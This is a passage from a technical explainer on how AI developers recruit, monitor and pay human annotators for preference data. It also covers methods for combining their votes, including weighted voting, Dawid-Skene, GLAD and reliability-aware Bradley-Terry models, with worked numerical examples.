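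Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement to strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. However, the general pool, which had no specialist requirement, had a kappa of 0.896 after filtering, almost the same as the 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code. The pools labelled different questions, so these similar scores don't show that the specialist requirements were useless. A developer could test whether the requirements helped by comparing the pools' raw labels on the same questions.

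### Two contractors and two patterns of labels

After averaging, the labels from Scale AI's three pools in HelpSteer3-Preference clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those from Translated clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the models' answers differed less.

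Neither explanation fits all the data by itself. The prompts came from two collections of real chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and the more recent WildChat:

| Dataset or part | Contractor | Prompts | Comparisons | Labels cluster around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | 18,638 | "Better", in both directions |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | 4,918 | "Better", in both directions |
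| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 8,857 | "Better", in both directions |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 8,063 | A tie |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 9,125 | A tie |

Neither the choice of contractor nor the source of the prompts can fully explain the strong labels. Scale AI also supplied the labels for HelpSteer2-Preference, which cluster around a tie, and the code prompts received strong labels even though they came from ShareGPT. Scale AI may have changed its annotator training between the projects, or programs may give annotators clearer grounds for a strong preference.

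The guidelines allowed such habits to develop. Annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 before comparing the two. A difference of one point could count as either "slightly better" or "better", and a difference of two as either "better" or "much better". Two annotators who gave identical ratings could therefore record different strengths of preference. Nvidia could find out how much the contractor matters by asking both contractors to label the same few hundred comparisons.

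### Expert pay and clearer instructions

Nvidia describes its contractors' pay only in general terms, saying that Scale AI adjusts pay for skill and local living costs and that Translated pays at least the local minimum wage. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) presents a benchmark, not a training set, that tests how well reward models judge answers about images. Through the contractor Surge AI, the researchers recruited experts in mathematics and 30 college subjects, as well as annotators for general questions, at $250 an hour. Three people judged each item, so an item would cost $62.50 if each person took five minutes.

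The experts noticed problems that an answer key would have missed. For the mathematics and college-subject questions, Yasunaga and colleagues gave the experts responses that had reached the correct final answer, then removed about 40% of these responses because the experts found flaws in the reasoning.

In a pilot, annotators disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Some objected to answers over details that were unclear in the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. The share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness then rose from 61% to 75%, and a similar measure of agreement about which response was better rose from 63% to 75%.

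These figures include agreement by chance. Three people guessing "yes" or "no" would all give the same answer 25% of the time. Some of the gain may have come from practice during the pilots rather than from the new wording. Some presumably came from annotators no longer raising doubtful objections, a few of which may have been right. Even so, rewriting a page of instructions costs far less than hiring more experts at $250 an hour.

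### xAI's move to specialists

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, calls its annotators AI tutors. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of them and told staff that it was shrinking its team of generalists, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which cites Business Insider. The team's Slack channel went from more than 1,500 members to just over 1,000 in a few hours, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). xAI then announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold, in fields including science, finance and medicine.

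Around the same time, xAI set its tutors tests in those subjects and in coding, safety and Grok's personality. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* lists one test for "shitposters and doomscrollers", so xAI evidently counted familiarity with internet culture as expertise. A test is better evidence of skill than a CV if people who do well on it also give better labels.

In March 2026, xAI was advertising for bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). On June 3, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the company had paused this kind of hiring, and described the pause as a potential shift in how xAI develops its technology.

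xAI seems to have paused hiring AI tutors because its human resources department could not keep up with applications. Bloomberg's sources gave this reason and did not expect the pause to be permanent, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026). Within a week, *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the company was recruiting Chinese tutors, so the pause may not have covered every role. xAI still had hundreds of experts training Grok on June 9, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

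xAI's decisions show that it was willing to pay for specialists. They are weak evidence that specialists' preference labels improved Grok, partly because tutors also do other work, such as trying to provoke unsafe answers and annotating audio and video.

### Gold items, monitoring and incentives

Developers need to check that annotators keep paying attention after they start work. They can mix in gold items, which are comparisons with trusted answers, or have an expert relabel a sample of each annotator's comparisons and count the matches. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why expert relabeling often works badly as a check on preference labels.

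In their model, an annotator judges a share η (eta) of comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The chance of matching the expert is:

P(match) = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how strongly the expert and a careful annotator lean towards the same responses. It is near 0 when most comparisons are close calls, because even careful people often disagree about those.

Suppose careful annotators and experts each choose the more popular response 70% of the time, so c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. An annotator who is always careful matches the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on only 80% of comparisons matches 56.4% of the time. A developer would need about 6,000 checks to tell these two annotators apart with a 10% risk of error in each direction. If careful annotators and experts each chose the popular response 95% of the time, the match rates would be 90.5% and 82.4%, and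 a little over 100 checks would be enough.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how many checks four real datasets would need, generously assuming that the checker knows how often people in general prefer each response. Three of the datasets would need roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator. The fourth, Skywork, would need far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. For someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check could mean relabelling several hundred. The researchers point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

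They recommend repeating items instead and checking whether annotators agree with themselves. If a careful annotator still guesses on 10% of comparisons, the always-careful person in the example would repeat their own label 95% of the time and the less careful one 86%. About 65 repeats would be enough to tell them apart. A short pilot provides fewer than that for each person, but its combined repeats can still describe the pool as a whole.

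Repeated items measure effort, though, and this model has no term for knowledge. A crowdworker who always chooses the more confident response would pass the test perfectly but get the warfarin question wrong both times. Careless annotators may not choose at random, either. Someone who rushes by always choosing the longer response will also look consistent.

Gold items can catch these habits if the developer designs them to. For example, the developer could write comparisons in which the confident response is wrong, and have pharmacists confirm the answers. Because the answers are clear, the developer learns more about the annotator from each item than from an ordinary comparison. But gold items only test for errors the developer has thought of, and passing easy ones is weak evidence that an annotator can judge harder questions.

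Gold items also suit some kinds of question better than others. Liu and colleagues stress that preference labels usually have no true answer. That is right for the tone of a poem, but whether a drug combination is safe does have a true answer. Coyne advises against using gold items at all when annotators are supposed to represent the public, because this would penalise people for disagreeing with the developer.

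A developer can also link pay to the results of these checks. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score. They measure how far each falls short of the ideal case where the developer can see an annotator's effort directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with rising pay.

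The difference arises because annotators in this model dislike risk. Luck can decide whether someone near the threshold gets the whole bonus, and the company has to compensate them for that uncertainty. With steadily rising pay, one unlucky check reduces their pay only slightly. These results come from theory and simulations, not from a trial with paid annotators. People who earn more for repeating their own labels might adopt a rule that is easy to repeat, such as always preferring the longer answer.

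### What developers leave out

Coyne notes that in technical reports the reasons for annotation choices are often "partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". Sometimes even the company paying for the labels lacks the relevant information. Wang and colleagues, for example, could only guess whether Scale AI had trained its annotators to give stronger labels.

Laboratories rarely disclose how much weight they give an expert's label compared with a crowdworker's, or with a thumbs-up from a user who has passed no test. For anyone combining different pools, this is the most important omission, because without the weights an outsider can't tell whether a company's specialists have much influence on its model or are greatly outnumbered by everyone else.

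HelpSteer3-Preference is a partial exception because anyone can inspect the data. Each pool of annotators labelled a separate set of comparisons, so scientists and generalists never labelled the same one. If training counts each comparison once, the general pool supplies about 46% of the data, the code pool 22%, the multilingual pool 20% and the science pool 12%. These shares reflect how many comparisons of each kind Nvidia collected, not how reliable each pool is.

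The training method can also change how much influence each annotator has. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues tested a loss that counts a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. This loss gives a contractor whose annotators habitually choose strong labels more influence on the reward model, even if those annotators know no more than others.

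## Combining several votes on one comparison

Combining several people's labels is easiest when the question has a correct answer and the developer knows from gold items how accurate each annotator is. Often the developer has to estimate those accuracies from the labels being combined, but the best way to use the accuracies is the same.

### Majority vote

Majority vote records whichever response most annotators chose. The usual argument for it is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that every voter is right with the same probability p and that voters make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of voters N, the probability that the majority is right is:

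P(majority right) = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to N

Here h is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h people from N. If p is above 0.5, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. When crowdworkers are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right about 90% of the time. If p is below 0.5, adding voters lowers the majority's chance of being right. When nine crowdworkers are each right 45% of the time, their majority vote is right about 38% of the time.

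Random guessing is right half the time, so accuracy below 50% suggests that something is misleading people. Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose crowdworkers are right on 80% of ordinary comparisons but only 30% of those where the wrong response sounds more confident, and one comparison in five is of the second kind. Their average is still 70%, but a majority vote of nine crowdworkers is right only 80% of the time, and adding more crowdworkers would barely change that.

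Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, explain that larger majorities are more trustworthy if every voter does better than chance. They also give an example where this condition fails, with two voters who are right 80% of the time and one who is always wrong. A two-to-one majority is then right 67% of the time, but a unanimous vote is always wrong. If unanimous labels on gold items are no more accurate than split ones, the developer should not rely on majority vote for that kind of question.

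### Weighting votes by accuracy

Majority vote ignores differences in skill. We can account for them by using each annotator's accuracy to update the odds that a response is correct. Suppose responses A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. An annotator with accuracy p votes for A with probability p if A is correct, and with probability 1 − p if B is correct. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same factor.

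If the annotators' errors are independent, the developer can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer adds up the weights of the votes for each response and chooses the response with the larger total. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) presents this as the rule most likely to give the correct answer. An annotator's weight depends only on their own accuracy. It is zero for an annotator who is right 50% of the time and negative for one who is right less often, whose vote then counts towards the other response.

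In the warfarin example, the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Each crowdworker is right 70% of the time and has a weight of 0.85. The three crowdworkers who chose response B have a combined weight of 2.54, so they outvote the pharmacist by 0.345. B's probability of being correct is therefore σ(0.345), or 0.585. B is the dangerous answer here, but if the annotators' errors were independent, the crowdworkers would be right in most such disputes.

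The three crowdworkers' votes add little to the pharmacist's. The pharmacist and any one crowdworker outweigh the other two, so the crowdworkers change the result only when all three oppose the pharmacist. Over many comparisons, the weighted vote is right 91% of the time, compared with 90% for the pharmacist alone.

Shapley and Grofman give an example with a larger benefit. Two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. One of the best voters alone scores 90.0%, a simple majority 87.7% and a weighted vote 92.7%, because the weaker voters decide only when the two strong ones disagree. (The weights printed in their paper are smaller than those here because they use base-10 logarithms, although the paper labels them as natural ones. Only the ratios affect the decision.)

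In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) tested weighted voting on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people who compared the movements of a simulated walking robot. Most individuals had error rates between 15% and 40%. They estimated the weights from patterns in the votes, without an answer key. Weighted votes beat majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by no more than four percentage points, and the gain was larger when skill varied more.

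In another simulation, 4 of 15 people wanted the robot to jump while the others wanted it to run. Early in the robot's training, one group had positive weights and the other had negative weights. A negative weight can therefore mean that someone has a different aim, in which case reversing their vote would misrepresent them.

The rule can also account for one mistake being more harmful than the other. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) adds a term for this and another for any prior reason to expect one answer. The odds in favour of response B are 1.41 to 1, so the developer should choose A if wrongly choosing B would do more than 1.41 times as much harm as wrongly choosing A.

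### Shared errors

The calculation changes if the three crowdworkers all chose B because of its confident tone. If they always make the same mistakes, their three votes contain no more information than one. The pharmacist's weight of 2.20 then exceeds the crowdworkers' single weight of 0.85, and the pharmacist is right with probability 0.79.

Wrongly assuming independence could greatly reduce accuracy. If the crowdworkers always voted together and the developer still counted them as three people, they would outvote the pharmacist in every disagreement. The combined labels would then be right only 70% of the time, 20 percentage points less than without the crowdworkers. Including them would gain only one point if their errors were truly independent, and that gain would disappear if they acted as a single voter on just 5% of comparisons.

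People can share errors without talking to each other. Dietrich and List point out in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that jurors all respond to the same evidence, so their votes are not independent even once the truth is fixed. Annotators likewise all read the same two responses.

The developer can estimate how many independent votes a group is worth by having everyone label the same gold items. For each person, the developer records a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct label, then calculates the correlation between each pair of records. If k people have an average correlation of φ (phi), the effective number of votes is:

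n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine annotators count as nine independent votes if there is no correlation between them, but as only about 3.5 if the correlation is 0.2. At that correlation, adding more annotators can never bring the total above five.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models acting as judges. On 1,000 preference pairs with known answers, the nine judges counted as 1.99 effective votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time and the predicted accuracy for independent judges was 99.5%. On a separate task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score on that task only from 72.0% to 72.2%. In Kohli's data, the estimate of n_eff stabilized after about 200 items.

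Human annotators may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But that estimate treats the majority label of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most of them made would not be counted. It could therefore miss the kind of error that matters in the warfarin example. The gold answers for such a test should come from a source that doesn't share the crowd's misconceptions.

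The formula is also only an approximation, because it summarises all pairs of annotators with one average. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people with related errors as a bloc, measuring how often the bloc is right, and giving it a single weight. For the three crowdworkers, the developer can check how often they are right on gold items where all three agree. If their errors were independent, they would be right on 93% of these items. If they are right on less than 90%, the pharmacist's label is more likely to be right than theirs.

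Shared errors also affect whom to hire next. *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, a mathematical analysis of combined forecasts, concludes that a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, and a large group mostly of the type whose members' forecasts are least correlated with one another. So a tenth crowdworker from the same pool may add less than someone from a different background who is no more accurate.

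### Accuracy that varies by subject

A single accuracy figure is misleading if an annotator knows one subject much better than another. Suppose an annotator is right on 90% of medical comparisons and 60% of legal ones, and labels equal numbers of each. The overall accuracy of 75% gives every vote a weight of 1.10. Separate accuracy figures give weights of 2.20 for medicine and 0.41 for law. If an annotator's errors on gold items cluster in one subject, the developer should use a separate weight for each subject.

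If annotators are weighted separately for each subject, each subject needs enough gold items of its own. An annotator who gets 18 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The corresponding weights run from 0.84, about the same as a crowdworker's, to roughly 3.5, which is enough to outvote three crowdworkers. If the weights change sharply with each new batch of gold items, the developer has divided the subjects too finely.

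A perfect score is also a problem because its log-odds weight is infinite. One remedy is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to every annotator's record. A score of 20 out of 20 then counts as 21 out of 22, with a weight of 3.04.

### Ties and strength ratings

An annotator may choose a tie because the responses are equally good, because both are bad, or because they can't tell which is better. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit that offered annotators "Tie" for equally good responses and a separate option, "Both bad / cannot judge". This distinction matters because a reward model should learn to give equal scores to equally good responses, but should not be trained on votes from annotators who couldn't judge.

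When annotators can't judge a comparison, the simplest approach is to leave them out of the count. The product-labelling system in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) does this and sends a comparison to a human adjudicator if the weighted votes on each side are equal.

Breaking ties in a fixed order is riskier. In MultiPref, labels favour response B over response A by 1.78 to 1. Only one tie-breaking rule changed the order of the models, and Jha attributes the change to this imbalance. A developer can check for the problem by reversing the tie-breaking rule and counting the labels that change.

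A label's weight can also depend on how strong a preference the annotator reports. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) codes MultiPref's ratings of individual qualities as 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, so a strong preference counts twice as much as a slight one. For factual questions, the developer can instead base the weights on the annotator's measured accuracy at each strength. If a pharmacist is right on 97% of gold items when choosing "much better" and 75% when choosing "slightly better", the weights should be 3.48 and 1.10. If the two accuracies are about equal, the pharmacist's stronger labels shouldn't count for more.

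### Soft labels

A soft label records a probability instead of a single winner. The developer can record the vote share, which estimates how much of the pool prefers a response, or use the log-odds rule to estimate how likely the response is to be correct. The two numbers can be very different. If independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, the majority is 93% likely to be right after a vote of either 3–0 or 6–3, because only the margin matters, but the vote shares are 100% and 67%.

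The methods also give very different labels for the warfarin comparison:

| Method | Probability recorded for response B |
|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% |
| Vote share | 75% |
| Log-odds weights, independent errors | 58.5% |
| Log-odds weights, crowdworkers' errors fully shared | 20.6% |
| Pharmacist's label overrides the others | 0% |

Coyne argues that a single winner may be defensible for objective facts, while the vote share is better for community standards, where the developer wants to know the spread of opinion. Even for facts, though, a single winner hides uncertainty. In the warfarin example with independent errors, it would treat a 58.5% chance as certainty.

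Some evidence suggests that vote shares help most with matters of taste. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, trained a reward model to account for how evenly ten votes were split on each comparison. The correlation between its predictions and people's estimated preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers, but stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer.

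The test had only 150 comparisons, and the ten votes came from one language model, not ten people. Such votes may be a poor substitute for a human crowd. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 different models reproduced the split in human opinion only about as well as two to four randomly drawn human labels would.

When a soft label represents the chance of being correct, the developer should check its calibration. Among gold items where the label gives a response an 80% chance, that response should be correct about 80% of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 39 human-labelled datasets. Vote shares were underconfident, with an average gap of about 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability from the votes tended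 to be overconfident.

Singer and colleagues prove that the optimal weighted vote is calibrated if its assumptions hold, including that annotators' errors are independent. If they don't hold, the developer can use gold items to find one number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. For vote shares, this adjustment reduced the average calibration gap only from 12.0 to 10.6 points. Averaging the vote shares with another method's probabilities before the adjustment reduced the gap to 8.5 points.

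### Letting an expert override the others

Under an override rule, the developer records the expert's label whatever anyone else chose. Nitzan and Paroush show that this is the best rule only if the expert's weight exceeds everyone else's combined, assuming that errors are independent and there is no other reason to favour either response. The pharmacist should therefore override two crowdworkers, whose weights add up to 1.69, but not three. To override three, the pharmacist would need to be right more than 92.7% of the time, although 90% is sufficient if the crowdworkers share enough of their errors.

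Letting an expert's vote override the others suits only questions that the expert's knowledge bears on. Even then, the label depends on which expert the developer happened to ask, which is a serious drawback when experts disagree as often as they did in MultiPref.

The developer can test an override rule by showing a second pharmacist some of the comparisons on which the first opposed all three crowdworkers. The second pharmacist should side with the crowdworkers about 57% of the time if everyone's errors are independent, but only about 26% of the time if the crowdworkers' errors are fully shared. If the rate is well above 50%, the override is probably replacing correct labels with wrong ones.

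Some datasets resolve disagreements by using one annotator's label without disclosing it. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined how a multilingual benchmark got its reference labels. Two annotators labelled each prompt, and a third pass was supposed to settle difficult cases. When the two disagreed and the third pass didn't happen, the published label matched annotator A's 98.7% of the time. This affected 10.6% of all prompts and 16.5% of Arabic prompts. The benchmark's published descriptions didn't mention the practice, and it was discovered only because the project had kept both annotators' original labels.

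## Estimating each annotator's reliability without an answer key

The log-odds rule needs each annotator's accuracy, but a developer may have few or no gold items. The developer usually has many labels from the same people, though, and these contain some evidence about who is accurate. People who are usually right will usually agree with one another, while someone who guesses will match anyone else only about half the time.

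The developer needs the correct answers to score the annotators, but also needs the scores to work out the correct answers. The usual solution is to start with a rough guess at the answers, score the annotators against it, use the scores to improve the answers, and repeat.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene developed this approach in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unknown. Their model gives each item a hidden true label and each annotator a confusion matrix. For preference labels without ties, this matrix records how often the annotator chooses each option when A is truly better and when B is truly better. It can therefore show that an annotator leans towards one label, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

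The method, called expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between two steps. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, write them out for preference labels as part of RGPO, a method for training language models. In simplified notation, the expectation step calculates how likely each true label t is for a comparison:

P(truth is t) ∝ π_t × C_1(t, y_1) × C_2(t, y_2) × …

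Here π_t is the share of all comparisons whose true label is t, y_j is the label that annotator j gave, and C_j(t, k) is the probability that annotator j gives label k when t is true. The maximization step then re-estimates the confusion matrices by counting:

C_j(t, k) = (comparisons that j labelled k, each counted by its P(truth is t)) / (all comparisons that j labelled, counted the same way)

It also resets π_t to the average of P(truth is t) over all the comparisons.

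Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all label the same 20 comparisons, and the developer takes the majority label as the first guess at the truth:

| Labels from Ana, Ben, Chloe | Number of comparisons | First guess | Probability of A after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 5 | A | 99.8% |
| A, A, B | 3 | A | 96.4% |
| A, B, A | 1 | A | 87.5% |
| B, A, A | 1 | A | 87.5% |
| A, B, B | 1 | B | 25.0% |
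| B, A, B | 1 | B | 25.0% |
| B, B, A | 1 | B | 8.0% |
| B, B, B | 7 | B | 0.4% |

The first guess is A on ten comparisons and B on ten, so each π is 0.5. Ana and Ben each match this guess on nine of the A comparisons and nine of the B comparisons. Chloe matches it on seven of the A comparisons and nine of the B comparisons, so she seems to choose B too often.

The expectation step uses these rates. When Ana and Ben choose A and Chloe chooses B, the three labels have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if B is better. The probability that A is better is 0.243 / (0.243 + 0.009), or 96.4%.

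The six patterns of two-to-one vote now give four different probabilities, because Ana and Ben have the same error rates. A vote from Chloe for B triples the odds that B is better, while her rarer vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by seven. In the next round, each of the three comparisons where Ana and Ben chose A and Chloe chose B counts as 0.964 of an A and 0.036 of a B. Chloe's estimated rate of choosing A when A is better falls from 70% to 67%, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing.

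Each round of EM raises the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the labels people chose. Dawid and Skene describe EM as a slow but sure way to maximise it. However, EM can stop at a local peak, where no small change helps but a very different set of estimates would fit better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by calculating a better starting point first.

The method also needs at least three annotators. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, which uses three radiologists as its example, explains that error rates cannot be estimated from only two independent observers. Two annotators choosing between A and B produce four possible pairs of labels, and only three of the four frequencies are independent. The model has five unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the share of comparisons on which A is better. With three annotators, there are seven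 independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

Dawid-Skene can be more accurate than majority vote when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* simulated twelve annotators with independent errors: five experts, five mediocre annotators and two who were usually wrong. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene was right 88.2% of the time and majority vote 81.2%. The gap shrank from 7.0 points to 3.3 when mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones. It was 8.7 points when annotators made different errors depending on the true label, a pattern that majority vote ignores but Dawid-Skene can represent with a confusion matrix for each annotator.

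The model also assumes that every item has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that even extensions with separate subgroups of annotators keep this assumption. Huang and colleagues describe their hidden preference as a statistical summary of the labels, not necessarily an objectively correct answer. If so, an annotator's reliability score on a question of taste mostly measures how closely their labels match everyone else's. Someone who prefers surprising prose to easy prose could get a low score without making a mistake.

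### Items of different difficulty

Dawid-Skene gives each annotator the same error rates on every comparison. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model called GLAD that also estimates how hard each item is:

P(label is correct) = σ(ability × ease)

An annotator with an ability of zero is guessing, and one with a negative ability is wrong more often than right. Ease is always positive and approaches zero on the hardest items, where everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when an item's ease is 1, but 62% of the time when it is 0.25.

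Whitehill and colleagues tested the benefit of modelling difficulty on 1,000 simulated images, half easy and half hard, with 50 labellers. Everyone was always right about the easy images. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad labellers 54%. GLAD gave the wrong label on 4.5% of the images, Dawid-Skene on 8.4% and majority vote on 11.2%. (The paper gives 25 good labellers for each bad one, but majority vote would then almost never fail, so the ratio must be the other way round.)

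The bad labellers were right on 77% of all the images. A model that averages over easy and hard images therefore gives too much weight to their votes on the hard ones, where they were almost guessing.

Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 online workers to tell smiles of enjoyment from social ones in 160 photographs. GLAD's combined labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority vote, a difference of ten photographs. Labelling every smile as social would have matched the experts on 64%.

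Difficulty matters especially if the developer sends hard comparisons to experts. Suppose a pharmacist is right on 95% of ordinary comparisons and 75% of hard ones, but labels only hard ones. A model with no term for difficulty could rate the pharmacist below a crowdworker who is right on 85% of easy comparisons. Dawid-Skene is such a model, so its estimates can only describe the comparisons each person received, although Huang and colleagues argue that it avoids penalising experts who get hard comparisons because it estimates the truth and the reliabilities together. Giving experts and crowdworkers some of the same comparisons makes their scores easier to compare.

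### Adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry model

Dawid-Skene and GLAD treat each comparison as a separate item, which wastes information when a response appears in several comparisons, as in InstructGPT's rankings. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C, they have also given some evidence that A is better than C. The Bradley-Terry model can use this evidence because it gives each response a score. To estimate reliability as well, it only needs an extra parameter for each annotator.

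Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added one in a model called Crowd-BT. It mixes the ordinary Bradley-Terry choice with its reverse:

P(annotator s prefers A) = η_s × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_s) × σ(r_B − r_A)

The parameter η_s (eta) is the probability that annotator s follows the true preference. A value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A value of 0.5 describes a spammer who clicks at random to get paid, and whose labels have no effect on the model's estimates. A value of 0 describes someone who consistently picks the wrong answer, perhaps because they misread the instructions, and the model reverses their labels.

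The Boltzmann model instead multiplies the difference between the scores by the annotator's reliability, β_s (beta):

P(annotator s prefers A) = σ(β_s(r_A − r_B))

A reliability value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0 describes a spammer, and −1 describes someone who reverses the answer. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) fitted a model of this form, called HBTL.

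The two models describe different kinds of unreliable annotator:

| Difference in score | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Boltzmann, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 77% | 82% |
| 6 | 80% | 95% |

In Crowd-BT, an annotator with η = 0.8 never has more than an 80% chance of choosing the better response, however obvious the answer. This model suits someone who occasionally stops paying attention. In the Boltzmann model, an annotator with any positive β will nearly always get obvious comparisons right, which suits someone who pays attention but misses subtle differences. Testing an annotator on a few easy gold items can show which model fits better.

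The labels also can't determine the scales of both the scores and the reliabilities in the Boltzmann model, because its predictions depend only on the reliability β_s multiplied by the difference in score. A reliability of 0.8 and a difference of 2 give 1.6, as do a reliability of 0.08 and a difference of 20. Multiplying every score by ten and dividing every reliability by ten therefore leaves all the predictions the same.

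*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by convention. After each round of fitting, the method shifts the scores to average zero and rescales them so that their root mean square, a measure of typical size, is one. It then rescales the reliabilities so that the predictions stay the same. The shift is necessary because, as in the standard formula, the predictions depend only on differences between scores.

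Reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves the predictions unchanged, so the labels fit a ranking and its reverse equally well. Shejole and colleagues start every annotator's reliability at 0.8, which amounts to assuming that people are mostly right.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is false by simulating 100 annotators who were right only a third of the time on average. Crowd-BT ordered just 10.9% of pairs correctly when it started by treating everyone as perfect, but 89.7% when it started from each person's accuracy on five gold pairs. The gold pairs gave only a rough measure of individual skill, but that was enough to prevent a mostly reversed ranking. When annotators were right two-thirds of the time on average, both starting points gave 86.9%.

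Most preference datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, and if everyone who compared them chose the same one, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference in their scores grows, so no finite scores fit best. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary opponent that every response beats once and loses to once. A reward model also helps because it calculates scores from features of the text, so comparisons on one prompt affect the scores on others.

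### BoRaEM and its results

Shejole and colleagues fit the Boltzmann model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. It uses a mathematical device, a hidden variable for each comparison, that makes the problem much easier to solve. With the hidden variables replaced by their expected values and the scores held fixed, each annotator's reliability has a simple formula:

β_s = ½ Σ d_i / (Σ κ_i d_i² + 1/v)

For each comparison i, d_i is the current score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected, so it is positive when they chose the higher-scoring response. The weight κ_i (kappa, but unrelated to the agreement statistic) is 0.25 when the current model predicts an even choice and shrinks as the prediction becomes more certain. The last term, 1/v, comes from a prior that centers reliabilities on zero with variance v, which Shejole and colleagues set to 1. BoRaEM alternates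 between this formula and a similar calculation for the scores.

Suppose an annotator with a current reliability of 0.8 has judged ten comparisons, each with a score difference of 1, and chose the higher-scoring response in eight. The formula gives a new reliability of 0.89. With 80 out of 100, it would give 1.21. The prior pulls estimates for people with few labels towards zero, the value for a spammer. That is a sensible precaution with anonymous workers, but it would also reduce the influence of a pharmacist who had time for only ten comparisons.

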